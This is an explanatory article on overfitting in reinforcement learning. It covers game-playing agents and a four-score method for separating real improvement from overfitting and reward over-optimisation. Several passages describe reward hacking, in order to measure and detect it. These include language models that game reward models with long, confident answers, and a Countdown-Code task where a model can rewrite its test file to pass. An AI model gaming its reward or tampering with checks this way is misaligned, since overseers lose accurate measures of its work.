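# Why overfitting is rare in reinforcement learning with perfect rewards, and when it returns

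## What overfitting means and what a reinforcement learning agent trains on

Overfitting occurs when a machine learning model does well on the data it trained on but badly on new data of the same kind. The idea comes from statistics and from supervised learning, where people give a model examples with the right answer to each. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical scores called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Chess programs and Atari players have learned this way, and more recently language models have too. Overfitting is a constant worry in supervised learning, but people seldom complain of it in agents that learn a game with an exact score, largely because the two kinds of learner train on different data.

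### Overfitting in supervised learning

A supervised model is trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the animals they show, or points on a graph. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the error between its answers and the labels. The answers to these examples are already known, so the error on new examples matters more. Practitioners estimate that error by testing the model on held-out data, which are labelled examples kept out of training.

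Curve fitting gives a small example of overfitting. *Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, a worked example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, fits polynomials of three different degrees to noisy samples of a cosine curve. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, so it misses the bend, and its mean squared error on held-out points is about 0.41. Degree 4 follows the true curve almost perfectly and lowers the held-out error to 0.043. Degree 15 is flexible enough to fit the noise in individual points, and the held-out error rises to about 180 million. That figure is an average over several splits of the data, and its spread is three times as large, so its exact size means little. On the training points, the best degree-15 fit is at least as good as the best degree-4 fit, because a polynomial of degree 15 can reproduce any polynomial of degree 4.

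The same divergence can appear as a single model trains. In its online machine learning course, Google plots the training error and the error on held-out data against the number of training steps. Both fall at first, but then the held-out error rises while the training error keeps falling or levels off. The two broad causes Google names are a training set that represents the real data poorly and a model that is too complex for the task. In either case, the model lowers its training error by learning accidental details of the training set. For example, memorising the label of one blurred photograph doesn't help the model label new ones.

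### A game of chess and a game of Breakout

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward (a single number) along with the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward collected in an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

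In chess, the state is the board position, an action is a legal move and an episode is one game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero receives no reward until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, which is scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and this score is the whole return.

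AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The move probabilities guide a search through possible continuations, and the network and search together make up the policy. The estimate of the result serves as a value network, which predicts the return still to come from a given state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures performance at the moment, from value, which measures it over the long run. A queen sacrifice that forces mate five moves later earns a reward of zero when it is played, but the resulting position has a value close to +1.

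The program learns by self-play, playing against current or earlier copies of itself. After each game, every position in it is labelled with the final result *z*. Training then reduces the squared error (*z* − *v*)² between that result and the network's estimate *v*, and shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred. The updated network plays the next games. The updating step alone is ordinary supervised learning, with positions as examples and results as labels. But the positions come from the program's own games rather than a dataset assembled beforehand, and each new batch comes from a slightly different player.

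In Breakout, an Atari game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, earning points throughout the game. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, part of the documentation for the Atari software, lists four actions (do nothing, fire, right, left), five lives, and point values that depend on a brick's colour. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced that software, the reward at each step is typically the change in score since the last frame. An episode runs from the reset of the game to its end, so the return is the final score.

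*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) trained a network to play Atari games from the screen alone. Its input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. It was a value network with one output per action, each predicting the return that would follow that action, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The policy was to take the action with the highest predicted return, except for an occasional random action to explore. After 10 million frames of training, the agent averaged 168 points on Breakout, compared with 31 for a human player with about two hours of practice and 1.2 for random play.

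### The agent's actions produce its data

Unlike a supervised data set, which is fixed before training begins, an agent's data set depends on what the agent does. In Breakout, the game does not serve the ball until the player presses fire, so in the extreme case, an agent that kept doing nothing would collect the same idle screen forever, with no reward and no end to the episode. Mnih and colleagues give a less extreme example: if the action the agent rates highest is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the agent then comes to prefer moving right, samples from the right will dominate instead.

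Chess shows the same dependence. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) used self-play to improve a chess network that picks its moves without any search. When they left out the part of the training objective that keeps a variety of moves in play, the network's games all came to follow a single opening line. They explain that the update gives credit only to moves the network actually plays, so a move whose probability reaches zero can never earn the reward that would bring it back.

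As a policy improves, it reaches new positions, which give the agent new data to learn from. If the policy narrows too early, the agent misses the experience that would have corrected it. This is a failure of exploration, because the agent stops trying actions whose value it does not yet know. The resulting poor play can look like overfitting, but it can happen even when the agent has not memorised any examples.

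The dependence also complicates testing. In supervised learning, a researcher can set aside every tenth example. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers the direct equivalent, withholding part of the agent's recorded experience from learning, and finds it inadequate. Such a test checks how well the agent uses the data it has, but ignores the effect of which data it gathered. A test that covers both has to hold out something larger than single steps of experience.

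### Levels and the generalisation gap

Researchers commonly hold out whole levels. A level is one fixed instance of a task: a maze, a game stage, a starting position or, for a language model, the text of a problem. Ordinary chess has one level, the standard starting position, though games soon diverge from it. Procgen, a collection of video games built for research on this subject, can generate as many levels as researchers want. The software builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels and researchers then test it on the full range. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced Procgen, recommends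 500 training levels for its own runs, which are longer.

The generalisation gap is the expected return on training levels minus the expected return on held-out levels. With *R*(π, ℓ) for the expected return of policy π on level ℓ:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \text{train}}[R(\pi,\ell)] - \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \text{held-out}}[R(\pi,\ell)]$$

An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on held-out ones has a gap of 3. Kirk and colleagues define this gap by analogy with supervised learning, where it is held-out error minus training error. The order of subtraction is reversed because an agent maximises reward, whereas a supervised model minimises error.

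Both terms of the formula must use the same reward, or their difference is meaningless. The training and test levels should also come from the same distribution. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) distinguishes out-of-sample error, which arises on new samples from the training distribution, from out-of-distribution error, which arises when the test comes from a different distribution. The gap here measures out-of-sample error. If an agent trained on mazes of one size gets a much lower return in mazes twice as large, that does not show that it memorised anything, because the conditions have changed.

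A small gap doesn't prove that an agent is skilled either. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that presses buttons at random will probably have a gap of about zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. In some Procgen games, the gap was small only because the agent also played poorly on the training levels. The gap should therefore be reported with the training and test returns. When the training and test levels are identical, as when an Atari agent is tested on the same game it trained on, the gap is zero by construction.

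### Perfect, true and proxy rewards

The generalisation gap is the difference in an agent's reward between two sets of levels, so it doesn't show whether the reward measures the right thing on either set.

The true reward measures what people want from the agent, whether or not the agent trains on it. A perfect reward equals the true reward in every episode. A proxy reward is one the agent trains on that can differ from the true reward. Whether a reward is perfect depends on the goal. For someone who wants a program that wins at chess, the result of the game is a perfect reward. But someone who builds a chess program to teach beginners wants instructive games, perhaps close ones, so a reward of +1 for every win is only a proxy reward.

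Even Atari agents have been trained on a proxy for the score. Because score scales vary widely between games, Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as +1 and every negative one as −1 during training, then judged the agent on the real score. A low-scoring brick in Breakout therefore earned the same reward as a high-scoring one. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, though the distortion was probably mild in Breakout, since breaking more bricks raises both the training reward and the real score. The problem is harder with language models, where the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained on human or model judgements to predict how good an output is. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained against a reward model can learn to write long, confident answers that score well but help the user no more than before.

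Over-optimisation is training on a proxy reward past the point where the true reward begins to fall. The proxy reward keeps rising because the agent is still getting better at earning it.

Overfitting is a matter of which levels the return comes from, rather than which reward is measured, as in over-optimisation. Lambert makes the same distinction for language models. In overfitting, the good and bad scores measure the same task on different data, whereas in over-optimisation the measure itself was never quite right. If an agent has memorised the routes through 200 mazes and earns a perfect reward for reaching the exit, testing it on a new maze reveals the problem. A chatbot that has learned to raise its reward model score with long, confident answers will also do so on new prompts, so testing it on more prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem. That requires a measure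 closer to the true reward. The reward gap is the difference between the two measures on the same levels, when both are on a common scale.

Some real cases are hard to classify. Miłosz and colleagues compared networks, including one that they trained further on chess puzzles alone. It made the largest gains in tactical accuracy in the study but lost roughly 260 points of Elo, the rating scale of chess. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated that far below an opponent should expect to score about 18 per cent of the points in their games. Solving puzzles is a proxy for winning games, so the network may have lost rating because it was trained on the wrong measure. But puzzles also start from unusual positions in which one move wins, and most positions in a game are nothing like that, so the loss may also come from training on the wrong positions. The changes in accuracy and Elo do not show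 whether one or both caused the loss.

That network training on its puzzles, the agent that memorised its mazes, and an agent that was simply getting better at its game would all have produced healthy-looking, rising curves. Which features of a training run determine whether a rising reward can be trusted?

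## Why games with an exact score leave little to overfit

A rising score in chess or Breakout usually means that the agent is getting better at the game, for four reasons. Every episode is a new sample, the agent is tested on the same game it trained on, and the score always records the result correctly. Also, when the agent overrates a move, it tends to play that move, lose reward and revise its estimate. Only the accuracy of the score is a property of the reward itself. The other three reasons concern where the agent's data come from and where people test it, and they account for most of the protection against overfitting in the experiments in this section.

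### Each episode is a new sample

A supervised model's training error is too optimistic, because training chose the model's parameters to fit those very examples. An agent's return does not have this flaw if the agent settles its policy before it plays the episode. The notation in Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, makes this easy to check. Write *D*<sub>π</sub> for the distribution of episodes that policy π produces, and *R*(*s*) for the return of an episode *s*. The quality of the policy is its expected return:

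$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_\pi}[R(s)]$$

After *k* − 1 episodes of training, the agent has a policy π<sub>k</sub> that depends only on those episodes. It then plays episode *s*<sub>k</sub>. Nothing in that episode could have influenced π<sub>k</sub>, so *s*<sub>k</sub> is a new draw from the policy's own distribution, and

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s_k) \mid \pi_k] = J(\pi_k)$$

Now let the agent play a test episode *s*′ with the same policy. Its expected return is also *J*(π<sub>k</sub>), so the expected difference between training and test is zero:

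$$\mathbb{E}[R(s_k) - R(s') \mid \pi_k] = 0$$

In other words, the return on a training episode is an unbiased estimate of the return on the next episode under the same policy.

Individual returns are noisy, so anyone judging a run needs an average. For a fixed policy whose returns lie between −*c*/2 and *c*/2, Wang and colleagues give a standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over *n* new episodes differs from *J*(π) by no more than

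$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Chess results run from −1 to +1, so *c* is 2. At 95 per cent confidence, an average over 100 games is within about 0.27 of the true value, and over 10,000 games it is within about 0.027.

The bound fails if the same episodes are used to choose the policy. Suppose a training run saves 1,000 versions of a policy, each with a true value of 0, and each version plays 100 games that it wins or loses by chance. The luckiest will have won about 66 games, for an average of about +0.32. In another 100 games, it would probably average around 0. Wang and colleagues require a bound that holds for every candidate policy at once, which widens the margin in this example from 0.27 to 0.46. Playing new games with the chosen version is simpler in practice.

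Reusing old experience does not bias the score curve, although it may harm the policy. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues stored its last million frames and sampled from them at random, so it could use a single step in many updates. If the network had overfit those frames, the agent would have played its next episode with a worse policy and scored lower. This kind of overfitting lowers the training curve, whereas in supervised learning the training error keeps improving and hides the problem.

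New episodes also make the updates themselves sounder, provided that each episode serves only once. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program and the predecessor of AlphaZero, had a policy network that learned in this way. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, started it from human games and then improved it by self-play. After each batch of games, the update made the moves of the winning side more likely and the moves of the losing side less likely:

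$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here ρ is the network's parameters, *p*<sub>ρ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of the move it played, and *z*<sub>t</sub> is the final result, +1 or −1. Averaged over new games, this direction is the gradient of the expected result. A supervised model on its second pass through a data set instead follows the gradient of its error on those particular examples.

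The policy network trained on 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games in all, and each batch produced one update. It went on to win more than 80 per cent of its games against the network it had started from. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, an open-source Go program that played no part in its training, so the improvement carried over to at least one unfamiliar opponent. (Self-play can still leave weaknesses that a different kind of opponent exposes.)

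This helps only if the episodes actually differ. If the game is deterministic and the policy always picks the same action in the same state, every episode is identical. The average return is then exactly right for that one sequence of actions, and programs have earned high Atari scores by memorising such sequences. The derivation covers only the conditions that the episodes come from. It extends to new levels when every episode uses a new level, as for agents trained on an unlimited supply of stages of CoinRun, a platform game.

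### A memorised solution can still be a solution

When an agent is tested on the same game it trained on, what it has memorised still earns points. An agent that memorises how to clear the first wall in Breakout will face the same wall in the next game. Memorising the labels of training photographs doesn't help an image classifier in this way, because it is tested on new photographs.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested an extreme case of memorization. Agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The best possible return in every maze was 2.1. In one version, the software flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. The flips stayed the same whenever a maze came up again, so an agent had no general rule to learn and could only memorize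 each maze. After training on ten such mazes, the agents earned the full 2.1 on them. On new mazes with ordinary rewards, agents with convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, averaged about −0.6.

Whether the policy counts as overfitted depends on where people intend to use it. The same policy would work well for someone who needed an agent for those ten mazes and be useless to someone who wanted one for mazes in general. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about people, who "overfit" routines such as riding a bicycle. The routine is fast and reliable until somebody reverses the action of the handlebars, and relearning it can then take months.

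Unlike the supply of new episodes, this protection makes memorising harmless rather than preventing it, for as long as the conditions hold. It matters more in some games than in others. Silver and colleagues estimate that chess has roughly 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which gives about 10<sup>123</sup> possible sequences. No network can store more than a tiny part of them, and an opponent's unexpected reply soon takes the game outside what the network has stored. A chess agent therefore has to generalise across positions even though it only ever plays chess.

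### An exact score contains no wrong labels

Real data sets contain mistakes, such as a wolf labelled as a dog, and a flexible model can lower its training error by learning the mistakes too. When a game's score is exact, every episode has the correct return, and an agent that raises its average return has done more of what people wanted.

The maze experiments tested how much this matters. With 1,000 training mazes and correct rewards, the convolutional agents averaged 2.0 on new mazes. When the software flipped each training reward with probability 0.2, the agents still earned 2.0 on the training mazes, counting the flipped rewards, but averaged only 1.1 on new mazes. An exact score prevents this because it gives agents no wrong rewards to memorise, but chess and Atari differ in how exact the training reward is.

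A chess program trains on the same wins, draws and losses that a tournament counts. The final score of an Atari game is an equally good measure of success for someone who wants a high score, but Mnih and colleagues trained their agent on rewards clipped to +1 and −1. Clipping limited the size of the network's errors and made it easier to use one learning rate for every game.

Clipping rewards could make training favour a worse plan. Suppose a player has time either to hit ten targets worth 10 points each or to hit one worth 200. The large target scores twice as much, but if each reward is clipped to 1, the ten small targets return 10 in total and the large one returns 1. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every rally is worth one point.

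Training also gave later rewards less weight, while the final score counts all points equally. Any harm from these changes would show up in the tests, which used the real score. The agent beat the human player on Breakout but scored 1,952 on Q*bert, compared with the human's 18,900. Mnih and colleagues attribute the shortfall on games like Q*bert to the need for long-term strategy. Clipping may also have contributed, but we can't tell from their results because they clipped rewards for every agent they trained.

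Even a perfect reward is exact only for the episode as a whole. A chess player can make 39 good moves and lose to a blunder on the fortieth, and all 40 moves then get a reward of −1. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the training signal in programs like AlphaZero as "only one noisy binary result per entire game". His Go program, KataGo, also trained on which player owned each point of the board at the end and on the winning margin. A comparison run without these extra targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Atari agents get some of this detail from the reward itself, because points arrive soon after the actions that earned them.

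The noise averages out if an agent trains on many games that pass through similar positions. With too few such games, its value network can memorise the noise, as happened with AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo's value network memorised exact results

AlphaGo's value network predicted the winner of a Go game from a single position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on human games from KGS, an online Go server, labelling each position with the final result of its game. These labels were correct, but the network overfitted badly. They then built a second data set from self-play, taking only one position from each game.

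| | Human games | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|
| Players | People ranked 6 to 9 dan | AlphaGo's policy networks |
| Positions | 29.4 million | about 30 million |
| Games | 160,000 | about 30 million |
| Positions per game | about 184 | 1 |
| Mean squared error in training | 0.19 | 0.226 |
| Mean squared error in test | 0.37 | 0.234 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.008 |

The two data sets have almost the same number of positions but differ in the number of separate results, so counting examples would not have revealed the problem. Neighbouring positions in a Go game differ by one stone and share the same label. Suppose Black builds an unusual shape in one corner by move 30 and goes on to win. The shape may stay on the board for the next 150 positions, all labelled "Black won". The network can lower its error on all 150 by learning that this corner means a win for Black, without learning anything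 about who is ahead. In a new game the corner looks different, so what the network learned about it doesn't help predict the winner.

More positions from the same game do not correct this, because they all repeat the same accidental result. If Black was losing until White blundered at move 200, nearly 200 positions that were losing for Black are labeled as wins. When each position comes from a different game, such a blunder mislabels only one position, and similar positions from other games outweigh it. The network had roughly four million weights, by a count from its published layer sizes, and the human data contained only about 155,000 training results, so the network could memorize many of them.

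The training errors also suggest that the network memorised less when it trained on self-play data. Its training error was higher on that data than on the human data (0.226 compared with 0.19), but its test error was much lower. The winner is usually uncertain from a single position, so even an ideal predictor would make errors. A higher training error can therefore be a good sign if it means that the network has stopped memorising.

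The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because Silver and colleagues also changed the source of the games. The human data came from many players with different habits, and 35 per cent of the games gave one side a handicap. In each self-play game, a network trained on human moves played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the improved policy network played the rest. The data set kept only the position right after the random move. The random move made the positions more varied, and because a single known policy played everything after it, the result was an unbiased sample of that policy's value from that position. Such results may be easier to predict than those of human games, so part of the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 could come from the change of players. Isolating the effect of sampling would require taking many positions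 from each self-play game and checking whether the difference between training and test error came back.

The self-play data set was also fixed. Training ran for 50 million batches of 32 positions, so the network saw each position about 50 times, counting rotated and reflected copies, but it still hardly overfitted. A large enough number of independent results can therefore prevent memorising, as can using each example only once.

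Later programs again took many positions from each game. AlphaZero used every position, and Wu's totals imply that KataGo recorded about 57 per game and used each about four times. Both programs kept replacing old games with new ones, so no result stayed in the training data for long.

KataGo's experiments also show that self-play with an exact result and a continuing supply of new games can still overfit when there are too few games for the amount of training. In one comparison, Wu had the program search 600 continuations on every turn, so each game took more computation and there were fewer games to learn from. An informal test of this setting, for which he gives no measurements, showed "major overfitting due to lack of data". He doubled the number of recent positions in the training pool to reduce the overfitting, but suspected that some remained early in training, because the program's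 strength jumped when a larger network took over. KataGo usually avoided the problem by searching deeply on only a quarter of turns and playing quickly on the rest, which produced more games from the same amount of computation.

### Overrated moves get tested in play

Suppose a chess agent overestimates a bishop sacrifice that actually loses. It will steer towards positions where it can make the sacrifice, lose those games and lower its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback. The policy picks actions whose value it overestimates, observes their true value, and so collects the data that correct the error. A supervised model that mistakes wolves for dogs does not receive more pictures of wolves as a result.

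This correction works only for moves the agent overrates. An agent that underrates a good move avoids it, so it discovers the mistake only if it sometimes explores.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes an experiment that removed the correction and kept the rest. It trained pairs of Atari agents with the same network design but different random starting weights. The active agent learned by playing the game. The passive agent received the same batches of experience in the same order but never chose an action during training. Both agents learned from the same game score, had the same steady supply of new data, and were tested on the same game. If those were enough, the passive agent should have done about as well as the active one.

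In most games the passive agent did much worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of states, on average across 57 Atari games. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions that the active agent usually took, which were common in the data. For rarely tried actions, the passive agent's estimates were little better than guesses, and overrating a single action could make it choose badly. An active agent would have tried that action and discovered the error.

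Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so insufficient training was not the cause. When Ostrovski and colleagues mixed in data from the passive agent's own play, the problem shrank substantially at a share of 10 to 20 per cent and disappeared at 50 per cent. They also copied a trained agent, froze the original and kept training the copy on the original's games. The copy's play quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. They liken the collapse to what happens when a supervised model trains for too long on a fixed data set.

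The passive agent's failure only partly resembles overfitting. A supervised model that overfits has learned accidental details of its examples, whereas the passive agent misjudged actions that its examples barely covered. The results also come mostly from methods in which the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a single inflated estimate can decide a move. Other methods may be less fragile. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an exact score and a stream of new data do not always prevent such errors when another agent's choices produced the data.

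An agent that chooses its own actions may still not correct its errors. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues learned what an action was worth before the game ended, by training towards the immediate reward plus its own estimate of the next state's worth. This technique is called bootstrapping. If the estimate for the next state is wrong, visiting the current state more often only reinforces the error. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a branching game of seven states that gives rewards only at the ends of the branches. The agent passes through the early states often and reaches each end rarely, so it keeps updating the early estimates from late ones it has not yet corrected. They also prove that in some larger games of this kind, the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the length of the game, even if the agent can learn from every possible step.

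AlphaGo and AlphaZero avoided this problem by training their value networks on final results, which could correct the value of an overrated position. The passive Atari agents, however, still failed in all but the easiest games when Ostrovski and colleagues gave them the active agent's targets in place of their own, so bootstrapping was not their main problem.

### Did overfitting look rare because nobody tested for it?

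A sceptic can object that reinforcement learning seemed free of overfitting because researchers did not hold out a test set. Zhang and colleagues observe that the usual formulation of the problem has no separate training and testing stages, and that researchers commonly reported results from the training environment. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mnih and colleagues note that supervised learning offers a validation set for tracking progress, but they tracked the average score per game instead. They also set aside a fixed collection of screens, but they used it to follow the network's predictions of future reward, which could not show whether the agent would play well in a new environment.

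As a partial substitute, researchers added randomness during evaluation. They started the game from varied points, or used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. Zhang and colleagues tried both on agents that had overfitted to a few mazes. The agents still scored well on their training mazes but failed on new ones. These methods detect a program that replays a fixed list of actions, but a network that recognises the maze can recover from a small disturbance and continue along its memorised route.

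The objection is right about the broad belief that agents trained by reinforcement learning do not overfit, because that belief rested largely on tests that could not have revealed overfitting. The objection is much weaker against the narrower claim about a fixed game. If the goal is a high score in Breakout, new games of Breakout are the right test data, and a researcher does not need to hold out other versions of the game. The agent's score on new episodes, played under the conditions in which people will use the agent, is already the quantity that a held-out test is meant to estimate.

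The reply holds only if the claim is narrow. Showing that the agent "has learned to play bat-and-ball games" would require testing it on other bat-and-ball games. Chess is an intermediate case, because the rules and starting position never change but the opponents do.

### How much the score protects and how much the data do

In the maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training mazes and the correctness of the rewards separately, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the average return on new mazes, out of a possible 2.1, for the three convolutional agents with the highest training returns in each setting.

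| Training mazes | Correct rewards | Each reward flipped with probability 0.2 | Each reward flipped with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With correct rewards, the agents earned the full 2.1 on their training mazes in every row, but their return on new mazes ranged from −0.1 to 2.1, depending only on how many mazes they trained on. When mazes were plentiful, as in the bottom row, correct rewards raised the return on new mazes to 2.1, from 0.5 in the noisiest setting. With only ten mazes, the agents failed on new ones whether or not the rewards were correct.

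These are small mazes and one learning method, so the exact proportions will not carry over to other tasks, but the direction agrees with the rest of the evidence. AlphaGo's value network and KataGo both overfitted to correct results when trained on too few games, and the passive Atari agents failed with the same score and the same data as their successful partners. An exact score removes wrong labels, but an agent can still overfit to chance patterns in a small sample. Most of the protection against a generalisation gap therefore comes from having enough independent episodes of the game the agent will go on to play, produced largely by its own choices.

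An exact score also rules out rewards that are wrong in the same way every time, which more data cannot fix. Random flips partly cancel out over many mazes, so the noisy columns improve towards the bottom of the table, but a consistent error does not cancel out. If a game always gave a bonus for something its owner did not want, a million new episodes would only teach the agent to collect the bonus more reliably.

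## Measuring whether a rising reward is real improvement

A reward curve can rise because the agent is improving, has memorised its training levels or is gaming the reward. A developer can tell these cases apart by scoring the policy with both the proxy reward and the true reward, on both training levels and held-out levels.

### The four scores and the two gaps

The developer sets some levels aside before training starts. To score a policy, the developer freezes it and has it play new episodes on a sample of the training levels and on the held-out levels, under the same conditions. Both rewards then mark every episode. Write *P* for the average proxy reward and *T* for the average true reward. The training curve follows *P*<sub>train</sub>, but the developer cares about *T*<sub>held</sub>, and the difference between them splits into two gaps:

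$$P_{\text{train}} - T_{\text{held}} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{held}})}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{held}} - T_{\text{held}})}_{\text{reward gap}}$$

The equation only subtracts *P*<sub>held</sub> and adds it back, so it holds for every run. The remaining score, *T*<sub>train</sub>, gives the reward gap on the training levels. If that gap is much larger than the gap on held-out levels, the agent has probably found mistakes in the reward that exist only in training, such as a wrong entry in an answer key.

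Some tasks need fewer scores. With a perfect reward, *P* and *T* are identical, so the only comparison needed is between training and held-out levels. If an agent will only play its training level, like the Breakout agent, it is enough to compare the proxy reward with the true reward.

To measure the reward gap, both rewards must be on a common scale. This is easy when both are pass rates, but scores from a reward model have no natural unit. A developer can divide each reward's change since the start of training by how much that reward varied among the starting model's answers. The size of the gap then depends on this choice of scale, but if the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, that will be true on any scale.

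An average gap can also hide errors that cancel out. If a verifier wrongly passes 10 per cent of episodes and wrongly fails another 10 per cent, the average gap is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap for each action and averages its absolute value, which would expose such errors.

In this example with invented numbers, three runs each train a language model on programming problems. The proxy reward is the percentage of programs that pass a set of automatic tests, and the true reward is the percentage that an expert finds correct.

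| Invented scores (%) | Before training | Sound run | Overfitted run | Over-optimised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, training levels | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Proxy, held-out levels | 40 | 78 | 50 | 78 |
| True, training levels | 40 | 79 | 79 | 37 |
| True, held-out levels | 40 | 77 | 49 | 35 |
| Generalisation gap (proxy) | 0 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Reward gap (held-out) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Proxy in training minus true on held-out | 0 | 3 | 31 | 45 |

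All three training curves rise from 40 to 80. The overfitted model has a generalisation gap of 30 points but still solves more new problems than before training (49 per cent, up from 40), so a large gap doesn't mean training did harm. The over-optimised model ends up worse than it started. If that model's true reward had reached 55 halfway through, the developer should have stopped there, but could only have known this by scoring several checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) during training.

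In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls over-optimisation a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. The difference shows in *P*<sub>held</sub>, the score when the levels change but the reward stays the same. In the overfitted run, the score drops from 80 to 50 when the levels change. In the over-optimised run, it drops only to 78, but falls to 35 when the reward changes.

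The four scores show where a fault is but not what caused it. A reward model can be wrong because it overfitted its own training data, and researchers disagree about how much over-optimisation this causes.

### What the patterns mean

The table compares each score with its value before training. Real runs often mix the patterns. For example, held-out scores may rise, but much less than training scores.

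| Proxy, training | Proxy, held-out | True, training | True, held-out | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Up | Real improvement |
| Up | Flat | Up | Flat | Overfitting to the training levels |
| Up | Up | Up, then down | Up, then down | Over-optimisation |
| Up | Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | The agent has gamed the reward from early on |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | The agent exploits reward errors on particular training levels |
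| Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | No learning: too little exploration, or a reward already at its maximum |
| Down | Down | Down | Down | Unstable training |

In each of the first five rows, the training reward looks healthy on its own. In *What Broke & Why*, an account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Hold out levels, not episodes

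New episodes on the training levels cannot reveal memorising, so the developer has to hold out whole levels. For language models, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly divides the gap between the measured training reward and the expected reward on all prompts into two errors, one from having a limited number of prompts and one from sampling only a few answers to each. Sampling more answers to the training prompts shrinks only the second error, so it cannot show how the model will do on new prompts.

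Closely related levels belong on the same side of the split. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of MGSM, a maths test that contains each question in many languages. If a model trains on the French version of a question, the German version is hardly a new level. An average over related questions is also less certain than an average over the same number of unrelated ones. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error almost doubled on MGSM and tripled on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage.

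Developers can overfit too, through the settings they choose, such as the learning rate. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends choosing settings on one group of Atari games and testing on the others. This precaution only matters if the method is meant to work on many games.

### Getting a trusted score when the true reward is expensive

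A program can easily compute the true reward for chess or a maze, but for a chatbot a person may have to judge every answer. A practical solution is to score every episode with the proxy and a random sample with the true reward, then compare the two scores for each sampled episode.

Suppose an expert checks 200 randomly chosen programs and finds 20 that passed the tests but are wrong, and none that failed but are right. The gap between the test reward and the true reward is then 10 points, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 points. If the expert found 70 per cent of the programs correct, that figure would have a standard error of 3.2 points. The gap can be measured more precisely than the true reward because the two rewards agree on most episodes.

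Researchers who study training methods can instead build a task whose true reward is easy to compute and hide that reward from the agent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model writes code to solve an arithmetic puzzle and earns the proxy reward if a test file returns "True". The model can rewrite that file. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the arithmetic is right, so any episode that passes the test file but fails the check must be cheating. Developers can learn from these results that a method is prone to cheating, but they can't get the true reward for their own task this way.

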